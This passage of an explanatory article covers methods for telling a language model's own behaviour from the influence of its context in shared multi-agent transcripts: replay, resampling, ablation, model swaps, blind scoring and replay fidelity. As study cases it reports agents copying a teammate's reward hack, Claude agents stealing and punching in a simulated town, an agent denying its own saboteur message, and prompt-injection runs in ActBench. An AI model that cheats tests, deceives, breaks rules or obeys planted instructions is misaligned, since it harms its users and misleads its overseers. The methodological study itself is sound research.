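# Telling a Language Model's Own Behavior from the Effect of Its Context: Replay, Ablation and Model Swaps

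## Why a shared transcript does not show whose behavior it records

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Most people use them one at a time, but developers now often put several in the same group chat, coding team or simulated town. Each model receives what the others have written and adds its own messages to a single running record, called a shared transcript.

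Readers of a shared transcript usually credit a striking message to the model named beside it. That model did produce the words, but it was replying to a particular conversation, and the transcript doesn't show what it would have written in a different conversation, or what another model would have written in the same one. Finding out whether the message was due to the model or the conversation requires running both comparisons.

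### How a model produces a message

A language model turns text into probabilities. It receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the message is complete. Everything the model receives before it begins a message is its history: the instructions, the earlier messages, the output of any tools. If $h$ is the history and the message $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, then model $m$ writes $y$ with probability

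$$p_m(y\mid h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_m(y_t\mid h,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A model and a history together determine a probability distribution over messages, and the message in the transcript is one sample from it. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

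In ordinary use, nothing carries over inside the model from one message to the next, so the program sends the whole history again at each call. Some services store the conversation on their own machines, and many reuse earlier computation to save money, but the new message still depends on the full text. This makes experiments possible, because anyone who kept the exact history can run the model on it a hundred times, with or without changing one line first.

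### What each model receives in a group chat

A turn is one message by one participant. A slot is a participant's place in the conversation, including its name, instructions and tools. Any model can fill a slot.

Chat models expect a conversation between two parties, a "user" and an "assistant", and a group chat has more than two. *llm groupchats*, a programmer's notes on building one, points out that many chat models require these two roles to alternate strictly, which raises the question of what to do when five people and bots have posted since the model last replied. The usual answer is to put the model's own earlier turns in the assistant role and everybody else's in the user role, with the speaker's name in front, and to merge neighboring user messages into one. Take a chat between a person, Ana, and two models:

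| Turn | In Claude's history | In Gemini's history |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks a question | user text headed "Ana" | user text headed "Ana" |
| Claude answers | assistant turn | user text headed "Claude" |
| Gemini disagrees | user text headed "Gemini" | assistant turn |

The words are the same in both columns, but chat training teaches a model to respond to user text and to treat assistant text as its own side of the conversation. Anima Labs' *ChapterX*, a framework for running models as bots on the chat platform Discord, supports this format and an older one, "prefill", in which the model receives the conversation as a script. Each line starts with a name and a colon, and the script ends with the model's name, and the model continues from there. Only the name distinguishes the format of the model's earlier lines from that of everyone else's.

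Software also shortens the history. The sample settings for ChapterX pass on only the 400 most recent messages. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents (models that can act through tools) share a group chat and a goal. Each agent's prompt holds its identity, tools and goal, recent chat, a short record of its computer use and a memory file. The agent updates that file itself after every 40 actions and summarizes it when it grows too long. Two agents in the same chat can therefore work from quite different records of earlier events.

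None of the models received the chat in the form it appears on screen. ChapterX therefore logs every request in full, and an investigator who has only the visible chat has to guess what each model received.

### Four things that could explain one message

Suppose a model in a group chat refuses a harmless request. It may refuse such requests everywhere. Or the conversation may have turned to danger and refusal, and almost any model would have refused at that point. The refusal may also depend on both the model and the conversation, so that this model refuses after that kind of conversation but others don't. Or it may be a rare outcome that would probably not happen on another run. The invented rates below show what each explanation predicts for the model in question (A) and a comparison model (B), each given a quiet history and the actual one.

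| Source of the refusal | A, quiet history | A, actual history | B, quiet history | B, actual history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| The history | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| The combination | 5% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The transcript is a single draw from the "A, actual history" column. The first three explanations predict the same refusal rate there, so close reading cannot distinguish them. Chance predicts a rate of 5 percent rather than 60, which makes a refusal twelve times less likely. The refusal would be decent evidence against chance if somebody had chosen the message in advance. Usually, though, somebody picked it out of thousands because it was striking, and thousands of draws are certain to include a few rare ones.

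Real cases will be less tidy than the table. Models have habits of their own. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that debates between copies of one model settle into end states typical of that model. The history also contains several things that might cause the behavior, including the instructions, the other models' words, the model's own earlier words and whatever its tools returned.

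### Ten messages can amount to one observation

A natural response is to look for repetition. If ten messages in a row, from several models, all make the same odd claim, that seems much harder to put down to luck. It would be, if the ten were independent. In a shared transcript each message becomes part of the history for the next, so the probability of the whole sequence is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{10}\mid h_0)=\prod_{i=1}^{10}p_{m_i}(y_i\mid h_0,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

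where $h_0$ is the opening history, $y_i$ is now a whole message and $m_i$ is the model that wrote it. (This simplifies a little, because each model receives its own rendering of the earlier messages.)

Suppose a model makes a claim 10 percent of the time unprompted, and 90 percent of the time when every model before it has made the claim. Ten models responding independently would all make the claim in one conversation in ten billion. If they respond in sequence and each sees the earlier replies, the probability that all ten make it is $0.1\times0.9^9$, or about 1 in 26. Dependence this strong can occur in practice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94 percent of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

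Statisticians measure the loss as an effective sample size. If every pair among $n$ messages has correlation $\rho$, the messages carry about as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n=10$ and $\rho=0.5$ that comes to 1.8. The formula is a rough guide here, since neighboring messages probably correlate more than distant ones, and a single transcript gives no way to estimate $\rho$ anyway. That takes many separate conversations. The safe habit is to count conversations, and to treat the messages inside one as a single tangled observation.

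An episode from the AI Village shows how a group verdict can form. According to Kozobarich, the agents were playing a game in which some were secretly saboteurs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 let slip in the public chat that it was one, then denied having written it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group still began to doubt its records. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the slip apologized for "amplifying unverified information." Anyone who polled the agents that evening would have gotten several doubtful answers, most of them probably due to one confident denial.

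### Group chats and agent teams

Hobbyists and independent researchers ran into the problem early. In 2024 an organizer known as ampdot ran Act I, a set of Discord channels where people and models chatted together and the models could address one another. Manifund's *Act I*, the organizer's funding appeal on a grants site, lists among the participants Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, several versions of Llama 405B, and characters running on base models, which have had no training as assistants. In the appeal, ampdot argues that such a setting brings out behavior that laboratory conditions rarely elicit.

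Several of the appeal's findings are claims about what caused a behavior. It reports that refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet "infected" other agents and that Gemini picked up behaviors of the base models. It also reports that agents running on the same model, especially Claude 3 Opus, came to identify with one another as a single collective, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. This last observation has at least three possible explanations. The model may recognize its own style in other agents' messages. One agent may have suggested the idea and the rest continued it. Or the people in the channel, many of whom were fascinated by such ideas, may have steered the conversation there. The appeal gives no rates or comparison runs, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

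It helps that, as Ampdot noted, history in Act I did not carry over between channels. A habit that appeared separately in two channels therefore could not have spread from one to the other through the models' inputs unless a person carried it across.

One participant commented on the Manifund page that people learned things about the models' personalities from the group chat that one-to-one chats do not bring out. That may well be right, but a group chat also makes it harder to tell a model's personality from the influence of the other participants.

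The same problem has higher stakes when teams of agents have jobs to do. AI Village, which started on 1 April 2025 according to its FAQ, has grown from four agents to 27. Kozobarich reports that when one agent announces it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same, so a single message can make a whole team stop work early. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay on the Village, describes a post in which Claude Haiku 4.5 introduced itself as new to the project on day 238. Haiku wasn't new, and the essay suggests it may have copied an introduction by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The post's content is therefore weak evidence about Haiku, even though Haiku posted it.

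### Three violations in a simulated town

The best-documented case of contested attribution is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Four of the towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of all four.

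No agent in the Claude town committed a violation. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions (one punch and two thefts). But Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6 percent of actions in its own town to 0.4 percent in the mixed one.

Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, concludes that safety is "an ecosystem property" and that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics when placed with agents running on other models. It later disclaims any causal claim about the models. Euronews (2026) repeated the contrast between Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves and those that committed offenses in mixed towns, along with the company's term for it, "normative drift". The paper also uses the term, but cautions that its figures come from one representative run per town.

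Three violations may be too few to show that living in the mixed town affected how Claude agents behaved. Two of the twelve Claude agents lived there. If Claude agents were about equally active in both towns, and the violations had fallen on the twelve independently and at random, all three would have landed in the mixed town with probability $(2/12)^3$, about half a percent. That would suggest mixed company was the cause. But one agent, Kade, committed all three, and Kade had a persistent memory of its own past. If the three belong to one episode, the relevant probability is $2/12$, or 17 percent, which is too high to rule out chance. The announcement also gives 352 crimes for the mixed town while the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237, and a claim based on three events is sensitive to such differences in counting.

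The Grok result is better supported. At its rate in the all-Grok town, Grok would have committed about 105 violations in its 2,277 actions in the mixed town, but it committed 10. Akkil and colleagues also found that each town's general character was stable over repeated runs. The surroundings therefore very likely mattered for Grok, though it is less clear what about them mattered. The researchers suggest that law-abiding neighbors restrained it. But in an all-Grok town one punch can provoke the next, so a few feuds could produce a high rate without any difference in norms.

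The paper also argues that violation rates depend on the model, not the assigned role, because agents in the "risk researcher" role committed violations in 0.07 percent of actions with Claude and 3.6 percent with Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the all-Grok town, so the comparison changes the history as well as the model. Within the mixed town, one of the three Grok agents committed no violations.

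What would settle Kade's case is a set of runs from the moment before the first theft. The platform logs every action with its full context, so such runs are at least conceivable. Six tests apply, to this case and to any other shared transcript:

- Replay: run the model again from a chosen point on the recorded history, unchanged or edited.
- Resampling: draw many continuations from the same history and count how often the theft occurs.
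- Fresh rerun: give the model the same situation without the shared history.
- Ablation: remove or neutralize part of the history, for instance everything the Gemini agents wrote, and check whether the rate changes.
- Relabeling: keep the words and change the name or role attached to them.
- Slot swap: let a different model answer from Kade's slot on Kade's history.

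## Stating the claim so that a replay can test it

All six tests measure how often something happens. They apply to a claim such as "Claude agents turn coercive in mixed company" only after somebody decides which actions count as coercive, which histories count as mixed company, and what to compare those histories with.

### From a verdict to a probability

Start with a behavior and a rule for recognizing it. The rule gives every possible message $y$ a score $s(y)$, which is 1 if the message shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that model $m$ shows the behavior after history $h$ is then

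$$p(m,h)=\sum_{y}s(y)\,p_m(y\mid h),$$

the combined probability of all the messages that would count. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are far too many possible messages, but resampling gives an estimate of it.

In the earlier example of a refusal in a group chat, $h$ is the actual history and $h'$ is a quiet one. In these invented numbers, both the model and the history affect the refusal rate.

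| | Quiet history $h'$ | Actual history $h$ | History difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Model B | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Model difference | 15 points | 30 points | Interaction: 15 points |

The model difference compares two models on one history, $p(A,h)-p(B,h)$. The history difference compares two histories for one model, $p(A,h)-p(A,h')$. The interaction is the amount by which the history difference depends on the model:

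$$I=[p(A,h)-p(A,h')]-[p(B,h)-p(B,h')].$$

When the interaction isn't zero, how much of A's behavior is attributed to the model depends on whether the model or the history is changed first. The rate rises by 55 points from B on the quiet history to A on the actual one. Changing the model first attributes 15 points to the model and 40 to the history, while changing the history first attributes 30 to the model and 25 to the history. Anyone who reports that a behavior was "mostly the context" has therefore chosen an order, usually without realizing it.

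Which model reacts more strongly to the actual history also depends on the scale. The history raises A's refusal rate by more percentage points than B's, but it multiplies A's odds of refusing by 6 and B's by about 8. An investigator who wants to claim that one model is more easily swayed than another should choose the scale before looking at the results.

### Propensity, susceptibility and "any model would"

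"This model refuses harmless requests" is a claim about a whole range of conversations. The matching quantity is the model's propensity, the average of $p(m,h)$ over a stated distribution $D$ of histories:

$$P_D(m)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\,[p(m,h)].$$

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensities, or systematic tendencies, from capabilities, and warn that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model refuses 2 percent of the time in quiet chats and 60 percent in alarming ones. Its propensity to refuse is about 8 percent if one chat in ten is alarming and 31 percent if half of them are. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative without the mix of chats behind it. A single transcript of a refusal supports a much weaker claim, that the model can refuse at all.

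"This model refuses once others have refused" is a claim about susceptibility. If $h+Y$ is the history $h$ with feature $Y$ added, then

$$S_Y(m)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\,[p(m,h+Y)-p(m,h)].$$

A model that refuses 60 percent of the time whatever the others do has a high propensity and no susceptibility at all.

The claim "Any model would have refused there" is about one history and many models. It holds if $p(m',h)$ is high for every model $m'$ in a comparison set. The investigator has to name the set, because three models from one company represent "any model" poorly.

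Emergence AI's "normative drift" is a susceptibility claim in which the added feature is the presence of agents running on other models. Kade's three violations fit this claim, but they fit equally well with the claim that any model would have stolen in Kade's position, because nobody ran another model in that position.

### Why the transcript can't supply the missing rates

A transcript can't supply these quantities, because it comes from one cell of the table and a causal claim is about the difference between cells. Many published explanations of why AI agents fail still rely on transcripts of finished runs, which a person or a model reads to name what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such a label cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it, even if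 the reader is unbiased.

More transcripts don't fix this by themselves, because the suspected cause and the behavior may have a common source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 transcripts, whose creators found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose replaying the run from partway through, with the environment restored and only the suspected cause changed in the history.

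They illustrate the trap with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contain planted material meant to provoke unsafe actions. They asked which carrier, or route of delivery, led to the most unsafe runs. Replies from online services carried the planted material in 84.9 percent of the 9,199 classifiable unsafe runs. But the benchmark's designers had used service replies in 225 of the 266 classifiable task pairs, or 84.6 percent, so service replies would account for most unsafe runs even if every carrier were equally dangerous. The 84.9 percent figure therefore doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to service replies.

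Pakhomov and Nijkamp's counts also give the more relevant comparison. Agents acted unsafely in 57.9 percent of the attacks through service replies and 56.5 percent of the attacks through local files, memory and tool descriptions. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the kind of risky behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. How the attack reaches the agent could still matter, since the interval includes a doubling of the odds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp declared the comparison unevaluable under rules they had set before seeing the outcomes, partly because they could locate the agent's first exposure in 97 percent of the service cases but only 69 percent of the others. The example shows how easily a share of bad outcomes can be mistaken for an effect, though their general argument doesn't depend on this comparison.

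Another difficulty is that participants in a shared transcript help create the history they respond to. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) discuss this problem in experiments where people talk to a chatbot. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll each talking to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse. A researcher who compares people who had rude conversations with people who had civil ones is therefore largely comparing trolls with therapists. Likewise, if model agents that meet hostility commit more offenses, some of them may have provoked the hostility.

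Fresh and Shin recommend choosing which causal effect to estimate before designing the experiment, and randomly assigning the message at the turn being studied. They distinguish the effect of one message, with the earlier history held fixed, from the effect of a policy, which means using one conversational system instead of another from the start. An edited replay estimates the effect of a message, but only for the histories where the investigator made the edit. The effect of a policy, averaged over the conversations that might follow, can be estimated by running whole conversations with a different participant.

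### The case for reading first

Reading the conversation is still the best way to decide what to test. A conversation of 66 turns has 66 single turns and 2,145 pairs that could be removed, which is more than anyone would want to replay. Complete logs can also rule out some explanations, since a model can't have copied a phrase from a message it never received.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that readers choose well. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated back office. Each model knew that the run had failed and named one step and an action to replace it. They then restored the situation before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they replayed the agent's own action from the same point. The replacements raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points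 over the control, depending on which model proposed them. The control was needed because agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time even when they replayed their own action from a randomly chosen step.

The same experiment shows why a diagnosis should remain a hypothesis until somebody tests it. In one case, nine models proposed a corrected email to the customer, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Another model proposed changing the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent had succeeded in three of five attempts with its own action but failed all five after that change, a drop of 60 percentage points. Canale and Soulis also caution that a successful repair need not identify the original cause. An agent that forgot to check a document may recover if it is given the answer, regardless of why it forgot.

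### What to do with the replies to an edited message

Suppose an investigator reads a transcript and suspects that one message led an agent to steal. The investigator can remove the message, but other agents have already replied to it. Keeping their replies as recorded measures the message's direct effect on the tested model, while letting every agent respond anew from that point measures its total effect.

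The two can have opposite signs. Imagine a simulated town in which one agent posts that nobody is guarding the storeroom. A second agent responds with a promise to keep watch 90 percent of the time, and never makes the promise unprompted. The agent under test then steals at these rates:

| | No promise to keep watch | Promise to keep watch |
|---|---|---|
| No message about the storeroom | 20% | 5% |
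| Message about the storeroom | 40% | 10% |

The recorded conversation contains both the message and the promise. If the investigator removes the message and keeps the promise, the theft rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, so the direct effect of the message is +5 points. If everyone answers anew without the message, the promise disappears too, and the rate is 20 percent. With the message in place, fresh runs give $0.9\times10+0.1\times40=13$ percent, so the total effect is −7 points. The message raises the theft rate directly but lowers it overall because it also prompts the promise.

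Let $x$ be the recorded message, $x'$ its replacement and $r$ the recorded messages that followed, including any by the tested model itself. $R_x$ stands for what the participants write when they answer $x$ anew. Leaving out the earlier history, which is the same throughout,

$$\text{direct}=p(m,(x,r))-p(m,(x',r)),$$

$$\text{total}=\mathbb{E}\,[p(m,(x,R_x))]-\mathbb{E}\,[p(m,(x',R_{x'}))].$$

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) works through a similar reversal, in which redrawing one step has a total effect of +0.30 but a direct effect of −0.10. Its practical example is a document search that supports approving an application but also causes a later checking step to raise a flag.

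The direct effect is the natural measure of how a model responds to what it reads, and measuring it requires running only that model. The total effect also depends on how the other participants tend to respond, so all of them have to be available. It is the better guide for deciding whether to filter such messages out. The two effects are the same if the edited message comes immediately before the one under test.

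Each has its own weakness. A direct effect may be measured on a conversation that would hardly ever occur. In the storeroom case, the edited history contains a promise to guard a room that nobody has mentioned, and the model may react to that oddity. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how likely the recorded replies would have been after the edit.

The total effect is easy to measure against the wrong baseline. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it. In Mahale's four-step example, redrawing a step that had no influence on the outcome appeared to change it by −0.50, the same as redrawing the decisive step, because the comparison was with the single recorded outcome. Fresh continuations of the edited history should be compared with fresh continuations of the unedited history.

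Messages can also change the world outside the chat. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that editing the history while holding everything else fixed yields only a direct effect, and that finding the total effect requires branching from before the event. For example, deleting the report of a theft does not return the stolen goods to the storeroom. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate how large such effects can be with a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. Overriding the assistant at one step would have given an 82 percent chance of success. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 46 percent of that effect to the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and the rest to the patient's changed condition.

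### Scoring without knowing the condition

The scoring rule $s(y)$ should be definite enough that two people working independently would apply it the same way. For Kade, a program can check the rule "uses the theft tool on another agent's property within its next ten actions". A rule like "acts coercively" requires judgment, and scorers tend to drift toward the answer they expect.

Medical researchers have measured this drift. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons from 83 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not. The odds ratios looked about 14 percent more favorable to the treatment when the assessors knew. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that the exaggeration depended on the type of outcome. It was about 36 percent for subjective yes-or-no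 outcomes and close to zero in an analysis that mixed subjective and objective outcomes.

Language models used as scorers have a similar weakness. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Labeling a set as the judge's own selection, rather than another model's, raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, regardless of which model had selected it. Hiding the labels may not remove this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favored their own model's answers by 1.24 ranking positions when no names were visible, and revealing the names changed that by less than a tenth of a position. Chae and colleagues found no such preference when labels were hidden and they controlled for quality, perhaps because lists of ready-made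 ingredients have no writing style for a judge to recognize. If the messages have a recognizable style, the scorer should not be one of the models being compared.

The investigator pools the messages from all conditions, shuffles them, replaces names with neutral ones and gives the scorer each message without its history. If a message makes no sense alone ("Agreed, let's do it"), the scorer can also see the part of the history that all conditions share. Asking the scorer to guess each message's condition is a useful check, since accuracy well above chance means that the messages revealed the condition.

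Blind scoring doesn't remove mistakes, but it makes them less harmful. If a scorer catches a fraction $a$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction $b$ of the others, the measured rate is

$$q=b+(a-b)\,p.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are the same in every condition, errors only shrink the differences between conditions. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, a true difference of 40 points appears as 32. A scorer who knows the condition may have a different $b$ in each. If $b$ is 10 percent in one condition and 20 percent in the other, a behavior that never occurs will show a difference of 10 points.

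### Leaving out the message that started the inquiry

The original message should not count as one of the replays, because it was chosen for showing the behavior and was therefore certain to score 1. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent and the investigator runs 20 replays. With the original included, the expected estimate is $(1+20\times0.01)/21$, or 5.7 percent. The comparison condition includes no message chosen this way, so the expected estimates differ even if the two true rates are equal.

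*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. In one famous case, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Such anecdotes became less convincing after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing them. Summerfield and colleagues recommend always reporting how often a striking example occurred and in what circumstances.

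Cases that attract public attention are even more strongly selected. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined a social network for AI agents that had made headlines with posts about machine consciousness and new religions. It traced none of the viral phenomena to an agent whose posting times looked clearly autonomous, and concluded that people had probably staged much of what drew attention.

The chosen message can still suggest how to define the behavior and where to branch. The definition should be broader than the message, because hardly any replay will reproduce the same theft from the same agent at the same hour. If the investigator revises the definition after seeing some replays, the estimate has to come from new ones. Whoever picked the message also picked the history before it, so replays from that history can show how likely the behavior was at that moment, but estimating the model's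 propensity requires histories chosen without knowing how they ended.

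## Rebuilding the conversation so that it can be replayed

A replay from a recorded history is informative only if the model receives what it received the first time. To replay Kade's first theft, an investigator would need Kade's instructions, its memory, the results of its tools and the state of the town, along with the chat.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the service that ran it | The replay tests a different model with the same name |
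| Instructions and tool descriptions | A behavior that the instructions caused disappears |
| Names and roles, as sent to this model | The model treats its own lines as somebody else's, or the reverse |
| Shortened histories, summaries and memory files | The model receives events it had lost, or lacks ones it had kept |
| Hidden reasoning, if it was still in the history | The model loses the plans behind its earlier messages |
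| Tool results | Fresh results give the model something different to react to |
| Files, accounts, clocks and random-number generators | The same command has a different effect |
| Temperature, effort level, output limit and seed | Rates shift for reasons unrelated to the conversation |

Logging every request in full, as ChapterX does, captures most of this if the log also includes the responses. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) includes a good example of a record to keep with the log. The record lists the model name requested, the name returned, the server, the time of the calls and any extra settings, and it marks the provider's undisclosed defaults as unknown.

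The settings a program sends aren't always the ones that take effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while the same request succeeds through the intermediary OpenRouter. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. Even when the settings take effect, the service can change how much the output varies. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 document-checking prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times a day for two days. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying output on 31 of the prompts through Anthropic's own service, but on only 2 through Amazon's.

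### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, but they differ in whether that reasoning stays in the history at the next turn. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the older models o3 and o4-mini discard it after each turn. OpenRouter's *ReasoningContext* describes a setting for GPT-5.6 and newer that keeps or excludes reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward keep earlier reasoning by default, while Haiku models up to Claude Haiku 4.5 keep only the current turn's.

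Users can seldom read a model's reasoning. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy, which the user's program sends back on the next turn, and at most a readable summary written by a different model. Pasting that summary into the history is a poor substitute for the original reasoning, because the tested model never received the summary.

Editing a conversation can also remove later reasoning from the replay. The newest Claude models accept reasoning from earlier turns only if everything before that reasoning is unchanged, though older accounts are exempt for some of these models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents this rule as a defense against copying its models. If an investigator edits turn 10, the reasoning from later turns causes an error unless the investigator has chosen to have the service drop it. The edited replay would then lack reasoning that the control replay includes, so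 the two would differ in more than the edit.

The remedy is to remove the reasoning after the edited turn from both the edited and the control replays. A second set of control replays, with the reasoning intact, shows how much the removal matters. If the model steals in 30 percent of control replays with its reasoning and 5 percent without it, the theft depended heavily on the reasoning, and edited replays without it will reveal little about the original episode. Someone investigating another person's transcript may not be able to run the second set, because on several of the newest models only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it.

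### When the model has been withdrawn

Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI, for example, announced a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. Once a model is gone, no replay can show what it would have done, and running its successor shows only how the successor behaves. The investigator can still put other models in its place to test the claim that any model would have behaved that way. If only the other participants' models are gone, the investigator can still measure direct effects but not total ones.

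An organization that runs an open model itself can avoid this by archiving the model's weights and software. Suzuki recommends doing so, but found that 30 of 650 verdicts still changed when the same open model ran identical prompts on a different type of graphics processor.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, so identical requests should produce identical replies. None of the 14 commercial deployments Suzuki tested gave identical replies for every prompt, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one. But most of them weren't running at temperature 0, because eight rejected the setting and Google's four accept it but ignore it. The clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's service, which did run at temperature 0 and still changed its verdict on 4 of 70 prompts.

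Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1.$$

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up the long sums inside the model. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busier. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

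The lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City." With software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Suzuki confirmed the effect on another open model, Gemma 4, with eight programs sending requests at once. Without the fix, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. With the fix, all 350 replies matched those from requests sent one at a time, but the run was 18 percent slower.

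Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, doesn't guarantee the same reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but not the arithmetic. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas all 34 did on a system they controlled.

### Restoring files and tools

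Agents also change things outside the conversation. The most direct way to restore the environment is from a snapshot, a copy saved at the branch point. Without one, the investigator can start from a fresh environment and repeat the recorded commands. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, did this with coding agents, and 99.99 percent of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds the recorded model and tool results back to the program, stops if a request doesn't match the record, and switches to live models and tools at the branch point. If the original files are lost, *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses agents to reconstruct them from the record, and tests the result by repeating the tool calls and comparing their output.

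Matching output doesn't guarantee that the underlying state matches. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs by an agent working in simulated apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised that to 68. Most of the 26 extra mismatches under the declared settings were in text about when login tokens expired, and the final databases agreed in nearly all of those runs. In four others, the output and the verdict matched but the phone app's database differed.

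The differing text about login tokens did no harm here because the code was fixed in advance. A model reading that text might have responded to it.

### A snapshot that omitted its place in the random numbers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how a snapshot can pass a careful check and still be incomplete. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a model. They took snapshots at 24 points, covering six kinds of task, a low and a high number of blanks to fill in, and positions one third and two thirds of the way through. The main experiment had four steps:

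1. Start a run with a known seed, save a snapshot at the chosen point and let the original run continue.
2. Restore the snapshot into five new processes, each started with the same seed. Each copy has the same hash as the snapshot (a short fingerprint computed from the data).
3. Continue each copy with the same script.
4. Compare the sequence of tool failures and the final state among the copies, and then with the original run.

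The five copies matched at all 24 points. They differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. Two unrelated sequences of random numbers would have differed about as often.

The copies differed from the original run because they started at a different position in the random sequence. A seed determines a long list of numbers, and the original run had already used part of it, but the copies started again from the beginning. The snapshot didn't record the position, so the hashes could not reveal the mistake, and the copies matched each other because they all restarted at the same point. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original run at both failure rates. Repeating the recorded steps from the beginning also worked, because it used up the same numbers.

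The experiment used a script instead of a model, so it doesn't show whether such a mistake changes a model's behavior. The script retried failed tools, and the final score did not differ in any condition, so a check based on scores would have found nothing wrong. A model might react to an unexpected failure in ways that a script can't, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

### Exact replay and replay in distribution

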